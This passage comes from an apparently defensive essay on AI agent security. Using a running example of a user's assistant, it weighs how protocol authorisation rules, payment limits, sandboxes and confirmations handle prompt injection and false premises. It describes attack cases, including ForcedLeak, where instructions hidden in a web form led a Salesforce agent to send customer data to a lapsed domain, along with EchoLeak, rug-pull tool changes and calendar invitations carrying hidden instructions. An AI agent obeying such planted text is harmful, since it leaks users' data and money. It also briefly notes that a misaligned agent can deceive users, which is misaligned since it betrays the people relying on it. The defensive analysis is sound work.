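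The Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules cover which programs may call a server, and Zhou and colleagues trace how those rules changed. The first version, in November 2024, required no authentication. A revision in March 2025 made OAuth 2.1 the framework for logging in over the web, and another in June required servers to check that an access token had been issued for them. That check stops someone from using a token meant for Ana's calendar on her mail. The November 2025 revision changed how programs identify themselves. Padilla describes OAuth as optional in the protocol. This is consistent with the history, because the rules set out how a server should use OAuth but don't force every server to require a login.

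These rules don't address any of Ana's cases directly, because her assistant is the program she authorised. They would matter if another program tried to use the assistant's access.

The Frontier Model Forum's brief covers both questions but offers more on reach. It describes training, classifiers, sandboxes and CaMeL, and recommends asking the user to confirm irreversible or high-stakes actions. A confirmation could have saved Ana's letters but would help less against the forged invoice, and users approve nearly all such requests anyway. The Forum acknowledges that some confirmations may create "the illusion of oversight".

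On memory, the Forum warns that an agent can "carry a flawed premise forward indefinitely", as Ana's assistant would if it saved the false news of payment. The measures it then describes screen for injections or mark text as external, but none compares the premise with better evidence, such as the bank's records.

| Advice | Question it mainly answers | A: false account number | B: careless instruction | C: false news of payment |
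|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal trifecta and Rule of Two | Reach | Helps if spending counts as sensitive access | No help | Helps only by shutting out the email |
| National Cyber Security Centre | Reach | A cap limits the loss | Helps if the limits cover deletion | No help |
| OWASP's definition and filtering advice | Influence | Recognises the harm; filters miss it | Arguably recognises the harm; filters miss it | Recognises the harm; filters miss it |
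| Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules | Reach | No help | No help unless the server separates archiving from deleting | No help |
| Frontier Model Forum | Both, mostly reach | Confirmation helps if Ana checks the number elsewhere | Confirmation before deletion helps | Recognises false premises but offers no check on them |

### The case for limiting reach first

An article published by O'Reilly argues that companies put too much effort into stopping models from being fooled. Software can check definitively whether a payment exceeds a limit, however an attacker words a malicious instruction. The article proposes that ordinary software check every consequential action against a fixed policy, "regardless of why the agent proposed it". In its example, a purchasing agent may approve invoices of up to $50,000 from registered vendors, but needs a person's sign-off for anything over $10,000.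 The software would reject a payment of $1.2 million even if someone had misled the agent.

This is right about what to do first. A designer can set a payment limit and test it by trying to exceed it, without waiting for someone to learn how to track influence through a language model. Adaptive attackers have broken many defences that depended on the model's judgement. Limits also protect against careless users, which suspicion towards strangers cannot do. Four in ten servers in a large survey have no authentication, so basic access control is the more urgent job for many of their operators.

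However, the article's policy depends more on which sources are trusted than its argument implies. Someone had to decide which vendors belong in the registry. When an email asks the agent to pay an outstanding balance, the software checks the company's own accounts instead of relying on the figure in the email. Like Ana's list of saved payees, these checks depend on judgements about credibility that people made in advance.

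The policy is only as good as those earlier judgements. A forged invoice for $9,000 in a registered vendor's name would pass the limits in the example without anyone seeing it. The money would go to the vendor, who may not be owed it, if the account number came from the registry, and to the forger if it came from the invoice.

Such judgements can also go out of date. The same article recounts ForcedLeak, an attack that researchers at the security company Noma disclosed in September 2025. They hid instructions in a web form for sales enquiries, and a Salesforce agent that later processed the enquiry sent customer data to an outside domain. The software allowed the transfer because the domain was still on Salesforce's list of trusted destinations, even though the domain's registration had lapsed and the researchers had bought it for about five dollars.

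### Four substitutions to look for

Designers sometimes treat one safeguard as proof of something it can't establish. Four mistakes of this kind deserve a specific check.

Authenticating a server does not prove that its statements are true, though it can be mistaken for such proof. Surapani and colleagues call authentication "necessary but insufficient" even for deciding what a caller may do. Zhou and colleagues assume in their threat model that the server isn't compromised. That is reasonable in a study of logins, but a designer who assumed the same would have no defence against a server that sends false information. Agents tend to make this assumption by default because, as Padilla observes, they read tool descriptions and the contents of resources as "trusted context". The Frontier Model Forum, by contrast, warns that a compromised tool can also inject instructions.

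Even a trustworthy server passes on text that strangers wrote. Ana's bank is a good source on whether a payment took place, but the payer writes the description attached to it. A forger could send her one cent with the description "boiler invoice settled", and the bank would accurately report both the amount and the description. Her assistant should trust the bank's report that the cent arrived, but it should not rely on the description to conclude that the boiler invoice was settled.

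Read-only access can be wrongly taken as harmless. Stein writes that agents without tools to act are "limited in their direct impact", but adds that a misaligned agent with only reasoning tools can still deceive its users. The Forum is less careful when it says that a tool's risk depends on the data it can access, the state it can modify and whether it can communicate outside set boundaries. A tool that only reports whether bills have been paid would score low on all three, yet a false report could leave Ana's plumber unpaid. Fetching a web address can also send data out, as in EchoLeak. The Forum does address this danger by describing systems that stop agents from automatically opening addresses that aren't already publicly indexed.

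Designers can mistakenly assume that a sandbox's output is safe to use elsewhere. Pillar's findings show the danger when an agent writes a file inside a sandbox and another program runs it outside. The Forum sensibly suggests testing unfamiliar tools in a sandbox before giving them real data, but a test shows only how the tool behaved at the time. Padilla describes "rug-pull" attacks, in which a server changes what a tool does after the user has approved it. The O'Reilly article largely avoids the mistake for tool calls by having software check each one as though an untrusted party had requested it. For code that an agent writes, the article recommends containment but doesn't cover what should happen when a developer takes the finished program out of the container.

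Text that a trusted user pastes can be mistaken for the user's own words. The Forum divides prompt injections into direct ones, in which "a user directly inputs malicious content", and indirect ones, in which the system retrieves the content from an outside source. Ana's copy of the forged invoice fits neither description well, since she enters it herself and means no harm. OWASP's definition fits her case better because it allows for "a user inadvertently providing input that triggers unexpected behavior". But its categories still depend on the channel, so it would count the forger's words as direct input from Ana.

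The same confusion can arise even when nobody pastes anything. Proofpoint shows that an invitation with hidden instructions can appear in the recipient's calendar before they accept it. A designer who assumes that everything in Ana's calendar came from Ana would give a stranger's text the same authority as hers.
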